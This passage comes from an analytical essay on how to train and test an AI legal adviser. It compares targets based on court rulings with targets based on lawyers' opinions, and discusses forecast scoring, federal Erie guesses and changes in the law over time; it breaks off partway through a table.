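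The same calculation can be done for the fund recommendation with invented numbers. Suppose lawyers know that 85% of specialists would say "breach" if it were the right answer, and that 60% would say so even if it were wrong, because lawyers tend to be cautious. Before forming a view, each lawyer considers the two possibilities equally likely. A lawyer who then finds a breach treats her own conclusion as evidence, and puts the probability that "breach" is right at

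0.85 / (0.85 + 0.60) = 0.59

A lawyer who finds a breach predicts that 0.59 × 85% + 0.41 × 60%, or about 75%, of her colleagues will say "breach". A lawyer who finds no breach puts the same probability at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or 0.27, and predicts 67%. The average prediction of six lawyers who find a breach and four who don't is 72%. Only 60% actually say "breach", so the method selects "no breach".

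Votes and confidence are not enough to make this correction. Prelec and colleagues show this with two yes-or-no questions. On each, two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence, but the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Only people's predictions of how others will answer distinguish the two questions.

The method provably works for yes-or-no questions under strong assumptions. One answer must be correct, and at least some people must get it wrong. Everyone must start with the same background beliefs and know how the evidence would be distributed under each answer. Given the correct answer, each person's private evidence must be independent of everyone else's. The proof also assumes perfect probabilistic reasoning and an unlimited number of respondents, although the method can tolerate some simpler ways of predicting other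 people's answers.

In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Much of this improvement came from the questions on capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors, compared with 14% fewer on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues suggest also using the method for legal disputes but did not test it on any.

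Fiduciary disputes fit the assumptions poorly. Specialists read the same cases and treatises, so their mistakes are probably correlated. If Hart is right, some hard cases also have no correct answer until the court decides. With ten lawyers, the difference between 72% and 60% is smaller than the standard error of the opinion share.

A developer could avoid Hart's objection by asking lawyers which way the court will rule and what their colleagues will predict. The eventual ruling would be the correct answer. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested this approach on sport and elections. The table gives the percentage of outcomes each method predicted correctly.

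| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer | FiveThirtyEight's statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| American football, students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| US elections, people with the best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

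The method did slightly better than majority voting when the people knew the subject, but the largest gain was 3.5 races out of 110, which could easily be luck. A conventional statistical model did better every time. Among people who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method did worse than majority voting, so a developer should test lawyers' knowledge instead of relying on how they rate themselves.

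Even if the method works, it produces a single answer. Using that answer as a label would push a model's predictions towards 0 or 1, just as a majority label does, so the method cannot give the probability of a ruling by itself.

### Predicting votes before counting them

An intermediate design estimates both how the judges will split and how the court will rule. The developer trains a model to estimate the probability that each judge will vote for breach. The average of these probabilities is the expected share of judges who will find a breach, and applying the court's voting rule to them gives the probability that the court will find one.

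Two benches can have different chances of ruling for breach even if their judges vote for it at the same average rate. If three judges vote independently, each for breach with probability 0.6, a majority finds breach with probability 0.648. If one judge always votes for breach, another never does, and the third does so 80% of the time, the average is still 0.6. But the third judge's vote decides every case, so the probability of a breach ruling is 0.8.

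When the court has not yet chosen its panel, the developer also has to average over possible panels. If six judges on a court of ten would certainly find breach and four certainly would not, there are 120 possible panels of three. A majority would find breach on 80 of them, so the probability of a ruling of breach is 0.667. That probability becomes 0 or 1 once the court names the panel, even though no judge has changed their mind.

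Researchers have used several kinds of information to predict votes. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) trains a separate model for each justice on the words spoken at oral argument and predicts 73% of votes correctly. *The Utility of Text* (2014) combines justices' positions on scales of legal and political attitudes with the topics of the parties' briefs and of briefs filed by outside groups.

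Guimerà and Sales-Pardo used the other justices' votes in the same case to predict a justice's vote, but a forecaster cannot. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) therefore excludes those votes. Its model correctly predicts 70.9% of votes and 69.7% of case outcomes, and *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* also reports lower accuracy for case outcomes than for votes.

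Combining nine predicted votes does not improve accuracy, partly because some cases are close. If each prediction were right 70.9% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of the predicted votes would give the correct outcome in 91% of unanimous cases but only 56% of 5–4 cases. Correlated errors can explain more of the lack of improvement, because one mistake about a case may make most of the nine predictions wrong. Stiglitz's simulation includes a shared shock for this reason.

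The developer also has to choose which votes to count. In the health insurance case, Chief Justice Roberts voted to uphold the requirement as a tax but rejected it as a regulation of commerce. A model that predicts only votes on the result would miss his view on commerce, which may be what a later client needs to know.

The main obstacle for the AI adviser is that each district judge has too few past rulings. A vote-based model would have to rely on similar cases and similar judges, so its estimate for any one judge might be little more accurate than the court's average.

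### Language models asked for a view

A developer might hope to skip these steps by asking a general language model for its opinion. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 32 contested US Supreme Court issues. Each prompt described an issue, asked "What do you think?" and offered two answers. The study put each question to each model 30 times, in six versions, and recorded how often the model supported the Court's decision.

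They compared these figures with a survey of between 1,500 and 2,158 members of the public on each issue, and with the share of justices who had joined the decision. They also estimated how far documents in five large collections of training text supported the decision. Public opinion was often a poor predictor of the Court's decisions. For example, only 29.4% of respondents agreed with the decision in *Jones v. Mississippi*, which concerned life sentences for juveniles.

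Most models' answers had no significant correlation with the public's. The answers of two versions of OLMo, the only models whose exact training text was available, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with that text. The result for Llama 3 70B was less clear. Its answers had a correlation of 0.53 with a close substitute for its training text and 0.48 with Democrats' answers, which was not a significant difference.

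With only 32 issues, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weaker links with public opinion. Another language model rated the training documents, and its ratings matched a human's only moderately well. The comparison with the justices uses the share who supported the winning side, which is always above half, so it measures whether a model agrees more strongly with lopsided decisions, not whether it can predict which side will win.

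Aldahoul and colleagues instead prompted language models to pretend to be Supreme Court judges and choose one side, the other or neither. The current version of their study uses 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026, and individual justices' votes were available for 1,444 of them. A statistical model then placed justices and language models on one scale according to how they voted.

All 32 models shown on the scale were to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy. Yet most of the models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, because many of the Court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so. The same answers can look distinctly liberal or fairly balanced, depending on the measure.

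The studies also differ on where the models' opinions come from. Xu and colleagues emphasise the training text. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On survey questions about policy, the untuned models were mostly near the political centre, while the tuned versions were close to strong Democrats. Xu and colleagues tested only tuned models, so they could not measure this shift. They found no significant link with the tuning data, but those data covered fewer than half of the 32 issues. Training text may shape which issues a model treats differently, while tuning moves its overall position.

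The two studies' results show that "What do you think?" is the wrong question for a developer who wants either training target. How often an AI adviser answers "breach" over repeated runs measures neither the opinion share nor the ruling probability. The results do not show that language models are bad at estimating either one, because neither study asked the models how the Court would rule or how a group of lawyers would answer.

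## How can either target be tested against later rulings?

A developer who has trained one model on rulings and another on lawyers' answers can compare both models' outputs with later rulings. Repeated poor predictions would be evidence against the ruling model. Mismatches between the opinion model's output and the rulings would be evidence against that model only if someone had been using the share of lawyers who gave an answer as a forecast.

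### A fair test

The developer starts with disputes that no court has decided and describes the facts using only existing material, such as complaints and the firm's logs. Both models get the same description. The developer also names the court, writes down the exact question, and decides what will count as an answer. If the parties settle, or the court dismisses the claim because it was filed too late, the prediction is void. Setting these rules early makes it harder to exclude a case just because the result was bad.

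The ruling model then gives the probability that the court will find a breach, and the opinion model gives the share of lawyers who would find one. The developer stores these outputs, the date and the exact version of each model, preferably with an outsider who can confirm that nobody changed them. The judges and the parties should not see the outputs, since they might act on them.

Once the court rules, the developer can calculate each model's Brier score, where lower is better. For the fund recommendation, the ruling model outputs 0.8 and the opinion model 0.6. If the court finds breach, they score 0.04 and 0.16. If it finds no breach, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the opinion model looks better. Even if 0.8 is the true probability of breach, the opinion model will score better in one such case in five, but over many such cases the ruling model will average 0.16 and the opinion model 0.20.

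Finally, the developer compares these scores with the score from always predicting the base rate. Suppose courts found breach in 80% of earlier cases. A program that always outputs 0.8 also averages 0.16, so the ruling model's score is no evidence that it can tell one case from another. The base rate should come from cases decided before the test began, because no forecaster could have known the rate among the test cases.

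### What would refute an opinion model?

Suppose the opinion model keeps outputting 0.6 for cases in which the court nearly always finds a breach. Its Brier score against those rulings will be poor, which shows the developer that lawyers' views are a bad substitute for forecasts of this court. But the output is an estimate of the share of lawyers who would find a breach, and 60% may still be correct. If it is, adjusting the model to output 0.8 would improve its forecasting score but make it less accurate about lawyers' opinions.

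A new panel of lawyers could refute the model's estimate that 60% of lawyers would find a breach in the fund recommendation. The panel has to come from the same population as the original lawyers, answer the same question, and exclude anyone whose answers the model learned from. If only 40 of 100 such lawyers find a breach, the result is four standard errors below the estimate, and the model is almost certainly wrong about that case. A 40% result from a panel of ten would be much weaker evidence.

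Small panels are still useful if there are many of them. For each case, let q be the model's output, s the share of the panel that finds a breach, and n the number of lawyers on the panel. The developer calculates

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term removes the error that comes from asking only a few lawyers, so a perfect model's average over many cases is about zero. An average of 0.01 would mean the model is typically off by about 10 percentage points.

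The panel of lawyers should answer before the court rules. Lawyers asked about current law after a ruling will often repeat it, so asking them then would measure whether they know about the ruling. Apart from this timing, an opinion test doesn't depend on the court, so it takes weeks instead of years.

### How many rulings are enough?

Suppose one model is right in 70% of cases and another in 75%. If each predicts 100 different cases, the standard error of the difference between them is about 6 percentage points, which is more than the difference itself. By the usual convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. That requires the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of cases n for each model is then

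n = 2.8² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The test needs fewer cases if both models predict the same ones. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better, so the comparison depends on how often exactly one of them is right.

| Comparison | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|
| Two models, each on its own cases | 1,250 for each model |
| Two models on the same cases, with exactly one right in 25% of them | 780 |
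| One model against a fixed standard of 70% | 640 |
| Two models on the same cases, with exactly one right in 15% of them | 460 |

At the US Supreme Court's pace of about sixty cases a year, even 460 would take nearly eight years.

Scoring probabilities can require far fewer rulings than measuring accuracy. In the running example, accuracy can't separate the two models, because outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 both count as "breach". The models' Brier scores differ by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 from case to case, so about 125 rulings would be enough to detect the difference. This assumes that the outputs are always that far apart and that the rulings are independent. If the same three judges decide most of the cases, or one appeals decision settles thirty of them, the developer has less evidence than the same number of independent rulings would provide.

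### Rulings the model has already read

Few developers will want to wait for hundreds of new rulings, so most will test on old ones. A language model may have read about these during training, and a little memorisation is enough to spoil the comparison. If a model with a real accuracy of 70% remembers one outcome in six, its measured accuracy is

1/6 + 5/6 × 0.70 = 0.75

The safest test uses only rulings issued after the model's training data ended, with internet search switched off. The same rule has to apply to any other model that helps prepare the case descriptions. Replacing the parties' names is less reliable, because a model may recognise a famous case from its facts. A developer can also compare accuracy on rulings from before and after the training data ended. A sharp drop on the later rulings suggests memorisation, although those cases may be harder.

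By the time enough new rulings exist, the developer will probably have replaced the model, so the test can then evaluate only the training method. A small model trained from scratch can be tested on old rulings instead, if each prediction uses only earlier data, as in the random forest of Katz and colleagues. But a modern language model's training data already includes text from every year those rulings cover, and further training on old rulings doesn't remove what the model learned about the outcomes of later cases.

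### Good scores on the wrong disputes

Courts rule on an unrepresentative set of disputes, which can distort a test as well as the training data. In the earlier example of linked disclosures, the breach rate was 80% across all disputes but 61% among those tried. If the descriptions don't show which disputes are borderline, a model that outputs 0.80 is right for the whole group but will look overconfident by 19 points in the test. A model that outputs 0.61 will pass, but the figure it gives the firm will be too low for most of its clients.

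The developer can look for this problem by comparing the model's outputs for resolved cases with its outputs for void ones. If the average is 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, a good score on resolved cases is weak evidence of accuracy on void ones. Similar averages don't rule the problem out, because the two groups may differ in facts that the model never received.

### A court that predicts other courts

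US federal courts have predicted other courts' rulings for more than eighty years. They hear many disputes under state law, for example when a citizen of one state sues a citizen of another. Under *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), they could follow their own view of the common law, the rules made by judges, even where the state's courts disagreed. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2019) describes how a Kentucky taxi company took advantage of this by reincorporating in Tennessee, suing in federal court, and enforcing a monopoly agreement that Kentucky's highest court considered illegal.

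The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). A train had severed Tompkins's arm, and he sued in federal court to avoid a Pennsylvania rule that gave trespassers little protection. The Court held that there is no general federal common law and that federal courts must apply state law, including the decisions of the state's highest court. When that court hasn't answered a question, the federal court makes an "Erie guess" about how it would rule. The federal court may also predict that the state court would overrule its own precedent.

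An Erie guess has several features of a fair test. Experienced judges hear both sides, give a dated, written answer with reasons, and name the court they are predicting. But they predict rules of law, such as whether the state recognises a certain kind of claim, more often than results on particular facts. They also don't state probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

Shaull randomly sampled 100 Erie guesses by federal courts in the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from North Dakota to Arkansas, and used legal citation databases to find out how those states had responded.

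| State | Agreed | Silent | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Iowa | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Minnesota | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Missouri | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Nebraska | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| North Dakota | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| All | 23 | 72 | 5 |

Of the 28 guesses that got an answer, 23 were right, or 82%. But an Erie guess predicts how the state's highest court would rule, and not all of these answers came from that court. In Shaull's list, seven of the 23 agreements came from lower state courts, including five of the seven from Minnesota, and one of the five rejections was a Missouri statute. The highest courts agreed with 16 guesses and rejected four, an agreement rate of 80%. With only 20 answers, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

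Shaull's counts also include no base rate to compare with the judges' 80% accuracy. Federal courts often guess that a state will adopt the rule most other states use. If a program that always chose the majority rule would also be right 80% of the time, the judges' knowledge of state law added nothing to their accuracy.

The state courts had also seen the predictions. When the Arkansas Supreme Court adopted a test for what caused an asbestos injury, it discussed the federal decision that had predicted this. Minnesota's highest court relied on a federal decision when it defined "publicity" in privacy law. Some of the agreement between the predictions and the later rulings may therefore reflect the federal judges' persuasiveness rather than their skill at forecasting.

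### Silence is not confirmation

Shaull argues that a state that doesn't disagree with a guess essentially accepts it, and therefore counts only five of the 100 guesses as failures. Some evidence supports this argument. More than 39 of the unanswered guesses were at least fifteen years old, and state courts had often returned to the same area of law. In 2005, for example, the federal appeals court predicted that an injured person in Iowa could rely on a certain presumption of negligence without first disproving their own fault. Iowa's highest court has since decided at least three cases on that presumption without mentioning the prediction.

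But a court can reject a guess only when someone brings it a case that raises the same question. Most state supreme courts choose which appeals to hear and seldom explain why they turn one down. Those three Iowa cases may never have required the court to decide whether the injured person had to disprove fault. Shaull acknowledges that the reasons for the silence are unknown and that some states may not have had a chance to respond.

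State courts' silence on a guess seems to depend partly on how prominent the guess was. In this sample, they left unanswered 45 of the 52 guesses by federal district courts (87%), but 27 of the 48 by the appeals court (56%). State courts may notice appeals decisions more, or those decisions may involve questions that come up more often. Either explanation is simpler than silent agreement, because it is hard to see why states would agree with trial judges so much more often.

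The true success rate in this sample could be anywhere from 23% to 95%, depending on how the 72 silent cases would have turned out. A developer should leave silent cases out of the score. Otherwise a model could earn an excellent score by predicting answers to questions that courts never reach.

### A wrong guess that lasted five years

Brogan's *Less Mischief, Not None* (2015) examines a federal court's prediction about Pennsylvania's law on defective products. Pennsylvania courts followed the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. In *Berrier v. Simplicity* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit predicted that Pennsylvania's highest court would switch to the newer Restatement (Third). The prediction was reasonable because several members of the state court thought the existing law was incomprehensible. According to *Carpenter v.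 Shu-Bee's, Inc. et al*, a later federal decision, the state court had also agreed in 2008 to hear a case on this question.

Pennsylvania's court did not make the switch, despite several opportunities over the next five years. The Third Circuit kept its prediction anyway, partly because a rule binds later panels of the court to what an earlier panel decided. Mondaq (2012) reports that the court reaffirmed the prediction in 2011. In the meantime, an injured person's case depended on which courthouse heard it, the kind of inequality that *Erie* was supposed to end. Brogan thinks the two Restatements would lead to opposite results in many cases, if not most.

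Brogan still wants federal courts to predict boldly, using every source a state judge could use, but to correct their errors faster. A deployed model's errors also go uncorrected if its developer never updates it. A test should therefore record a new prediction whenever important evidence arrives, and score the later predictions as well as the original.

The eventual ruling shows why the developer needs to define the possible answers in advance. The American Law Institute's *PA Continues to Follow 2nd Restatement of Torts* reports that Pennsylvania's highest court declined to adopt the newer Restatement wholesale, but said that some of its principles had informed the court's approach. The guess was wrong if the question was whether the court would adopt the Restatement (Third), but arguably right if the question was whether the court would move towards it.

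Brogan writes that wrong guesses happen with surprising frequency in nearly all the federal circuits, which seems to contradict Shaull's count of five rejections in 100 guesses. Much of the difference may come from including guesses that never got an answer. Only 28 of the 100 got one, so the rejection rate among answered guesses was about 18 percent.

### When the guess is wrong but the judgment stands

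A later ruling can show that an Erie guess was wrong without helping the person who lost because of it. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, predicted that Texas would apply a four-year time limit to challenges to a lien on a home, and held that John and Bettie Priester had waited too long to bring theirs. Three years later the Texas Supreme Court held that there was no limit, and the Priesters asked the federal courts to reopen their case.

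The Priesters lost again in *Priester v. JP Morgan Chase Bank, N.A* (Costa, 2019), where Costa wrote for the Fifth Circuit that "Erie guesses are just that—guesses." One reason they lost was that they had waited fifteen months after the Texas ruling. More fundamentally, a court reopens a final judgment only in extraordinary circumstances, and a change in case law doesn't normally qualify. If it did, every Supreme Court decision that resolved a disagreement among lower courts would restart old cases.

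Another homeowner did better after the same wrong guess. Justia's *Alexander v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2017) summarises a decision that let her revive her claim against foreclosure, but not her claim for forfeiture. Costa explains that the homeowner had used a procedure that has a much lower standard and a deadline of 28 days after judgment.

The 2013 decision against the Priesters is still a valid final judgment, and a program collecting rulings could easily record it as showing that Texas has a four-year limit. That label is correct if the resolver is the federal court that decided their case. But if the resolver is the Texas Supreme Court, the decision is only a prediction, and the developer has to score it against the 2016 ruling.

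### Should a court predict at all?

Glassman argues in *Making State Law in Federal Court* that federal judges should stop guessing what another court will do. They should take the state's statutes and precedents seriously and, where these allow more than one answer, choose the one they think best. Glassman points out that *Erie* required federal courts to apply state law but did not define state law as whatever the state's highest court will decide.

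One of Glassman's examples is a dispute over commercial contracts under Illinois law. The federal judge, Richard Posner, described three possible rules and thought one was probably the most sensible, but he applied a different one because more states had adopted it and Illinois tended to follow the majority in such cases. Glassman objects that the court decided the parties' rights by a rule it considered inferior because it guessed that Illinois would choose badly.

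In another example, Ohio courts had to decide whether an employer gives anything in return when a worker it can dismiss at any time signs away a right partway through the job. A contract normally requires something from both sides. Most Ohio appeals courts that had considered the question by 2001 said that keeping the worker on was enough. Glassman thinks this was plainly wrong under ordinary contract doctrine, because the employer could still dismiss the worker a moment later. In 2004 the Ohio Supreme Court agreed with the majority.

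Glassman concludes that legal reasoning alone can't produce the "correct" answer to an unsettled question, because the state's highest court is free to choose another. The example also illustrates the two training targets. A forecaster who counted the lower courts' decisions would have predicted the outcome in Ohio. A lawyer who reasoned carefully from contract doctrine would have predicted it wrongly, but may still have had the better legal argument.

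Glassman's case for independent judgment is strongest for judges, who have the authority to decide the dispute in front of them. Even then, independent judgment can leave federal and state courts applying different rules, as they did for years in Pennsylvania. Glassman argues that someone who loses in federal court because of a wrong guess is no worse off than someone who loses in a lower state court that makes the same mistake. That may be true of one case, but it doesn't address a lasting split between the courts. The case for independent judgment hardly applies to an AI adviser, which has no authority to decide anything.

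### Asking the state court

A federal court can sometimes avoid guessing how a state's highest court would rule by sending that court the legal question, a procedure called certification. In *Sanders v. Boeing Company*, flight attendants had refiled a lawsuit after federal courts dismissed their first one, and the outcome depended on how a Texas statute extends the deadline for refiling. The Fifth Circuit said it could not make a reliable Erie guess and certified two questions.

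By 2019 nearly every state had some form of this procedure, but many accepted questions only from certain courts, and Missouri's highest court had refused to answer any because it believed it lacked the power. Shaull cites research that puts the average delay at about fifteen months, and argues that such a delay is hard to justify if the state court's answer usually matches the federal court's guess. But the agreement rate behind this argument comes from questions on which federal courts were willing to guess, and the questions they certify may well be harder. Glassman also considers certification impractical.

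A developer can similarly let a model decline to answer and refer a case to a lawyer. The test results then have to include how often the model declines. A model that answers only the easiest half of the cases and is right 90% of the time may be no better at forecasting than one that answers all of them and is right 75% of the time.

A developer can use the questions that courts certify as test cases, though neither the investment firm nor its AI adviser can certify one. The federal court writes each question before anyone knows the answer. An answer takes about fifteen months, which leaves time to record both models' outputs and survey a new panel of lawyers. If the state court answers, it rules on the law itself, without a jury or a dispute over what a client read. Certified questions are probably harder than average, so a ruling model's score on them may understate how well it would do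 on ordinary disputes.

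## What happens when the law changes?

In the 1980s many English councils signed interest rate swaps with banks, including Kleinwort Benson. The two sides of a swap exchange interest payments on an imaginary loan, one paying a fixed rate and the other a rate that moves with the market. Hales writes in *Law of restitution* that Kleinwort Benson and the councils it dealt with believed these contracts were valid. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* that councils had no power to sign swaps, which made the contracts void.

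Kleinwort Benson wanted its money back, but some of its payments were too old for an ordinary claim. Someone who paid by mistake has longer to claim. For about two centuries, however, English courts had refused to return money paid because of a mistake about the law rather than the facts. The House of Lords abolished that rule in *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Lincoln City Council* (1998). The judges also had to decide whether the bank had made a mistake at all, since it had shared the settled understanding of the law.

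Three of the five judges held that the bank had paid by mistake. In their view, when a court develops the law, its ruling applies to past dealings as well as future ones, so after *Hazell* the swaps counted as void from the day the parties signed them. That meant the bank had paid in the mistaken belief that it owed the money.

The dissenters, Lord Browne-Wilkinson and Lord Lloyd, accepted that the contracts were void but denied that the bank had been mistaken. They reasoned that a lawyer asked on the day of a payment would have told the bank to pay, and that a later ruling could change the legal effect of the contract but not what the settled law had been on that day. Hedley (1998), in a message titled *Kleinwort Benson* to a discussion group of restitution lawyers, similarly objected that one defence of the result relies on pretending that the law had always been what *Hazell* declared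 it to be.

The pretence is useful in practice because courts rule on events that have already happened. If new rulings never applied to the past, even the person who persuaded a court to change a rule would lose under the old one.

### Relabel old examples or date them

A developer with a collection of old contracts faces the same choice as the judges. Under the majority's approach, the developer changes the label on a 1985 swap from "valid" to "void" after *Hazell*. Under the dissenters' approach, the developer keeps the "valid" label on the 1985 swap, together with its date, and labels only later swaps "void".

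A model trained on undated rulings from before and after a change in the law learns an average that is wrong for both periods. Suppose courts found breach in 30% of 400 cases about linked disclosures. An appeals court then tightened the rule, and they found breach in 80% of the next 100. The model would learn a rate of (120 + 80) / 500, or 40%. If the developer includes the dates, it can learn 30% for the earlier period and 80% for the later one.

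Relabelling is easy for swaps, because *Hazell* made all of them void, but much harder for disclosures. If the older cases resemble the newer ones, 320 of the older cases would be breaches under the stricter rule instead of 120, so at least 200 labels would have to change. The appeals court has not identified which ones. A lawyer has to reread the cases and decide, so the new labels are the lawyer's opinions or forecasts, even though the developer set out to train on rulings. It is safer to keep the original ruling and its date, and to store any revised label separately with the name of whoever revised it.

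One date may not be enough, because courts and legislatures usually change the law in different ways.

| Who changed the rule | Old conduct, decided before the change | Old conduct, decided after the change | New conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court | Old rule | Usually the new rule | New rule |
| A legislature | Old rule | Usually the old rule | New rule |

A developer therefore needs to record when the conduct happened, when the court decided the case and, if the rule changed in between, who changed it. Both patterns have exceptions. Legislatures sometimes apply a statute to past events, and some American courts have limited a new ruling to future events, which the House of Lords declined to do in the swaps case.

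The right labels depend on what the system is for. An AI adviser deciding what to recommend today needs labels that match the law on the day of the conduct, which follows the dissenters' approach. A system that estimates whether a bank can recover money it paid in 1985 needs labels that follow the majority's approach, because a court hearing the claim now will apply the new rule.

### Following today's law or forecasting tomorrow's

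A model can also predict a change before it happens. Lower federal courts in the US may not act on such a prediction when the precedent comes from the Supreme Court. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), investors had sued their broker despite having agreed to settle disputes by arbitration. A 1953 Supreme Court decision allowed them to stay in court, but an appeals court thought later decisions had made it obsolete and sent them to arbitration. The Supreme Court agreed and overruled the 1953 decision, but said the appeals court should have followed it and left the overruling to the Supreme Court.

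The justices repeated this instruction in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), when they overruled a 1985 decision that had stopped public school teachers from giving remedial lessons inside religious schools. So a lower court can correctly predict how the Supreme Court will rule and still make a legal error by acting on that prediction.

Under this rule, two resolvers can have very different ruling probabilities for the same facts. Suppose a Supreme Court precedent clearly permits linked disclosures, but there is a 70% chance that the justices would overrule it if they heard the investment firm's case. A district judge who follows the rule will find no breach, so the ruling probability is close to 0 for the district court and 0.7 for the Supreme Court. An adviser that obeys current law should use the district court figure. But the firm may want to know both, because a new ruling could also apply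 to recommendations it makes today.

Federal courts have more freedom with state law, where they may make an Erie guess that the state's highest court would abandon its own precedent. Clerkin (2021), in *Predicated Predictions*, tried to find every such prediction since 1938 and check what the state court later did. The search found 97 predictions, 54 by district courts and 43 by appeals courts. State high courts later confirmed 46 and rejected 21, and had not addressed the other 30.

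The success rate is therefore 69% among predictions that got an answer and 47% among all predictions. Clerkin prefers the lower figure because an unanswered prediction still leaves federal and state courts applying different rules. That is a good reason if the concern is equal treatment, but the higher figure better measures forecasting skill. With 67 answers, the long-run rate for answered predictions could plausibly be between about 58% and 80%.

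State high courts rarely overrule themselves, so 69% is impressive compared with the likely base rate, unlike a figure for ordinary legal questions. But courts may be more likely to revisit an old question when they want to change the answer. Clerkin also collected only predictions of change, so the data don't show how often federal judges followed a precedent that the state court was about to drop.

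Clerkin also recorded the reasons the federal judges gave. The table shows the most common reason and the two reasons with the highest success rates, which count unanswered predictions as failures.

| Reason for expecting a change | Predictions | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every other state has changed its rule | 39 | 49% |
| The precedent is very old | about 23 | 57% |
| The legislature has changed related statutes | about 16 | 56% |
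| All predictions, whatever the reason | 97 | 47% |

Clerkin recommends that judges predict a change only when they can rely on the more successful kinds of reason. The evidence for this is thin, because with 23 predictions, chance alone typically moves a success rate by about 10 percentage points, which is the whole advantage of old precedents over the average. Predictions based on a combination of reasons did better. When other states had changed their law and the state court had hinted at a new direction in a later decision, that court confirmed 67% of the predictions. Clerkin warns that a single new case could change such figures substantially.

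Even the successful predictions were usually early. State courts took an average of eight years to confirm them, and about as long to reject the others. In 1957 a federal appeals court predicted that Mississippi would let injured people sue a manufacturer even if they had not bought the product directly from it. The state's high court agreed in 1966. Until then, an adviser that treated the prediction as current law would have applied a rule that the state court had not adopted. In Alabama, a prediction about which state's law governs a contract stood for 25 years before the state court rejected it.

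A prediction can also come true for the wrong reasons. In 1973 a federal judge predicted that Ohio would stop treating an injured person's own carelessness as a complete defence in certain railway accidents, and an appeals court disagreed. Ten years later the Ohio Supreme Court dropped that defence for all accidents, because the legislature had passed a new statute. Clerkin counts the prediction as "verified" but avoids the word "correct", since nobody knows how the Ohio court would have ruled in 1973.

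### Testing models on later cases

To find out whether a model can cope with changes over time, researchers train it on older documents and test it on newer ones instead of splitting the data at random.

*Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) compared the two methods on programs that assign topics such as health care or transport to legislation. The scores below combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 100.

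| Documents | Broad topics, random split | Broad topics, split by date | Narrower topics, random split | Narrower topics, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws | 89.3 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| EU laws | 86.8 | 79.3 | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| Biomedical articles | 86.5 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 68.6 |

For legislation, the random split overstated performance by seven to nine points. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried seven alternative training methods on the data split by date. Several helped considerably with rare topics, but none raised the overall score for UK laws on broad topics above 80.4. The labels are subjects rather than rulings, so a law about hospitals is still labeled as health care after a court reinterprets it. The drop reflects changes in what legislatures write about and how they write, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy a model loses when a legal rule changes.

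In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) use 14,910 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to compare models trained on past cases to predict future ones with models trained on a random split. They also vary how many years of past cases a model learns from.

Using more years of rulings reduces sampling error but adds bias if the law has changed. In the disclosure example, suppose that only ten rulings exist under the stricter rule. An estimate from those ten has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Adding the 400 older cases gives 128 breaches in 410 cases, or 31%, which is 49 points below the true rate of 80%, so the developer should discard the old cases. If the rate had instead risen from 75% to 80%, adding them would produce an error of about 5 points, and the developer should keep them.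 A developer who doesn't know how much the law has changed can't choose the right period in advance.

Accuracy may also fall on newer cases because they are of different kinds, even if the law hasn't changed. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tests how well programs predict the compensation that the European Court awards for non-financial harm. To separate this effect from a change in the law, it reserves the latest 2,897 judgments for testing and picks out 1,000 whose mix of characteristics resembles the older cases. If a model does badly even on those 1,000, a change in the court's practice becomes a more likely explanation, since the mix of cases is similar.

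### Noticing that a rule is out of date

To correct old labels, a developer first has to find out which precedents courts have overruled. Sentences in which a court changes the law are fairly easy to find. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) reports that language models identify them very well after training on 2,000 examples that lawyers picked by hand, mixed with randomly chosen sentences.

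Working out which decision a court has overruled is harder. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the full text of 236 US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones and asked them to name the overruled cases. To get credit for a decision, a model had to name every case it overruled. The best of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right for 73% of the decisions, and GPT-5 was right for 71%.

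| Date of the overruling decision | Decisions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 65% | 35% |
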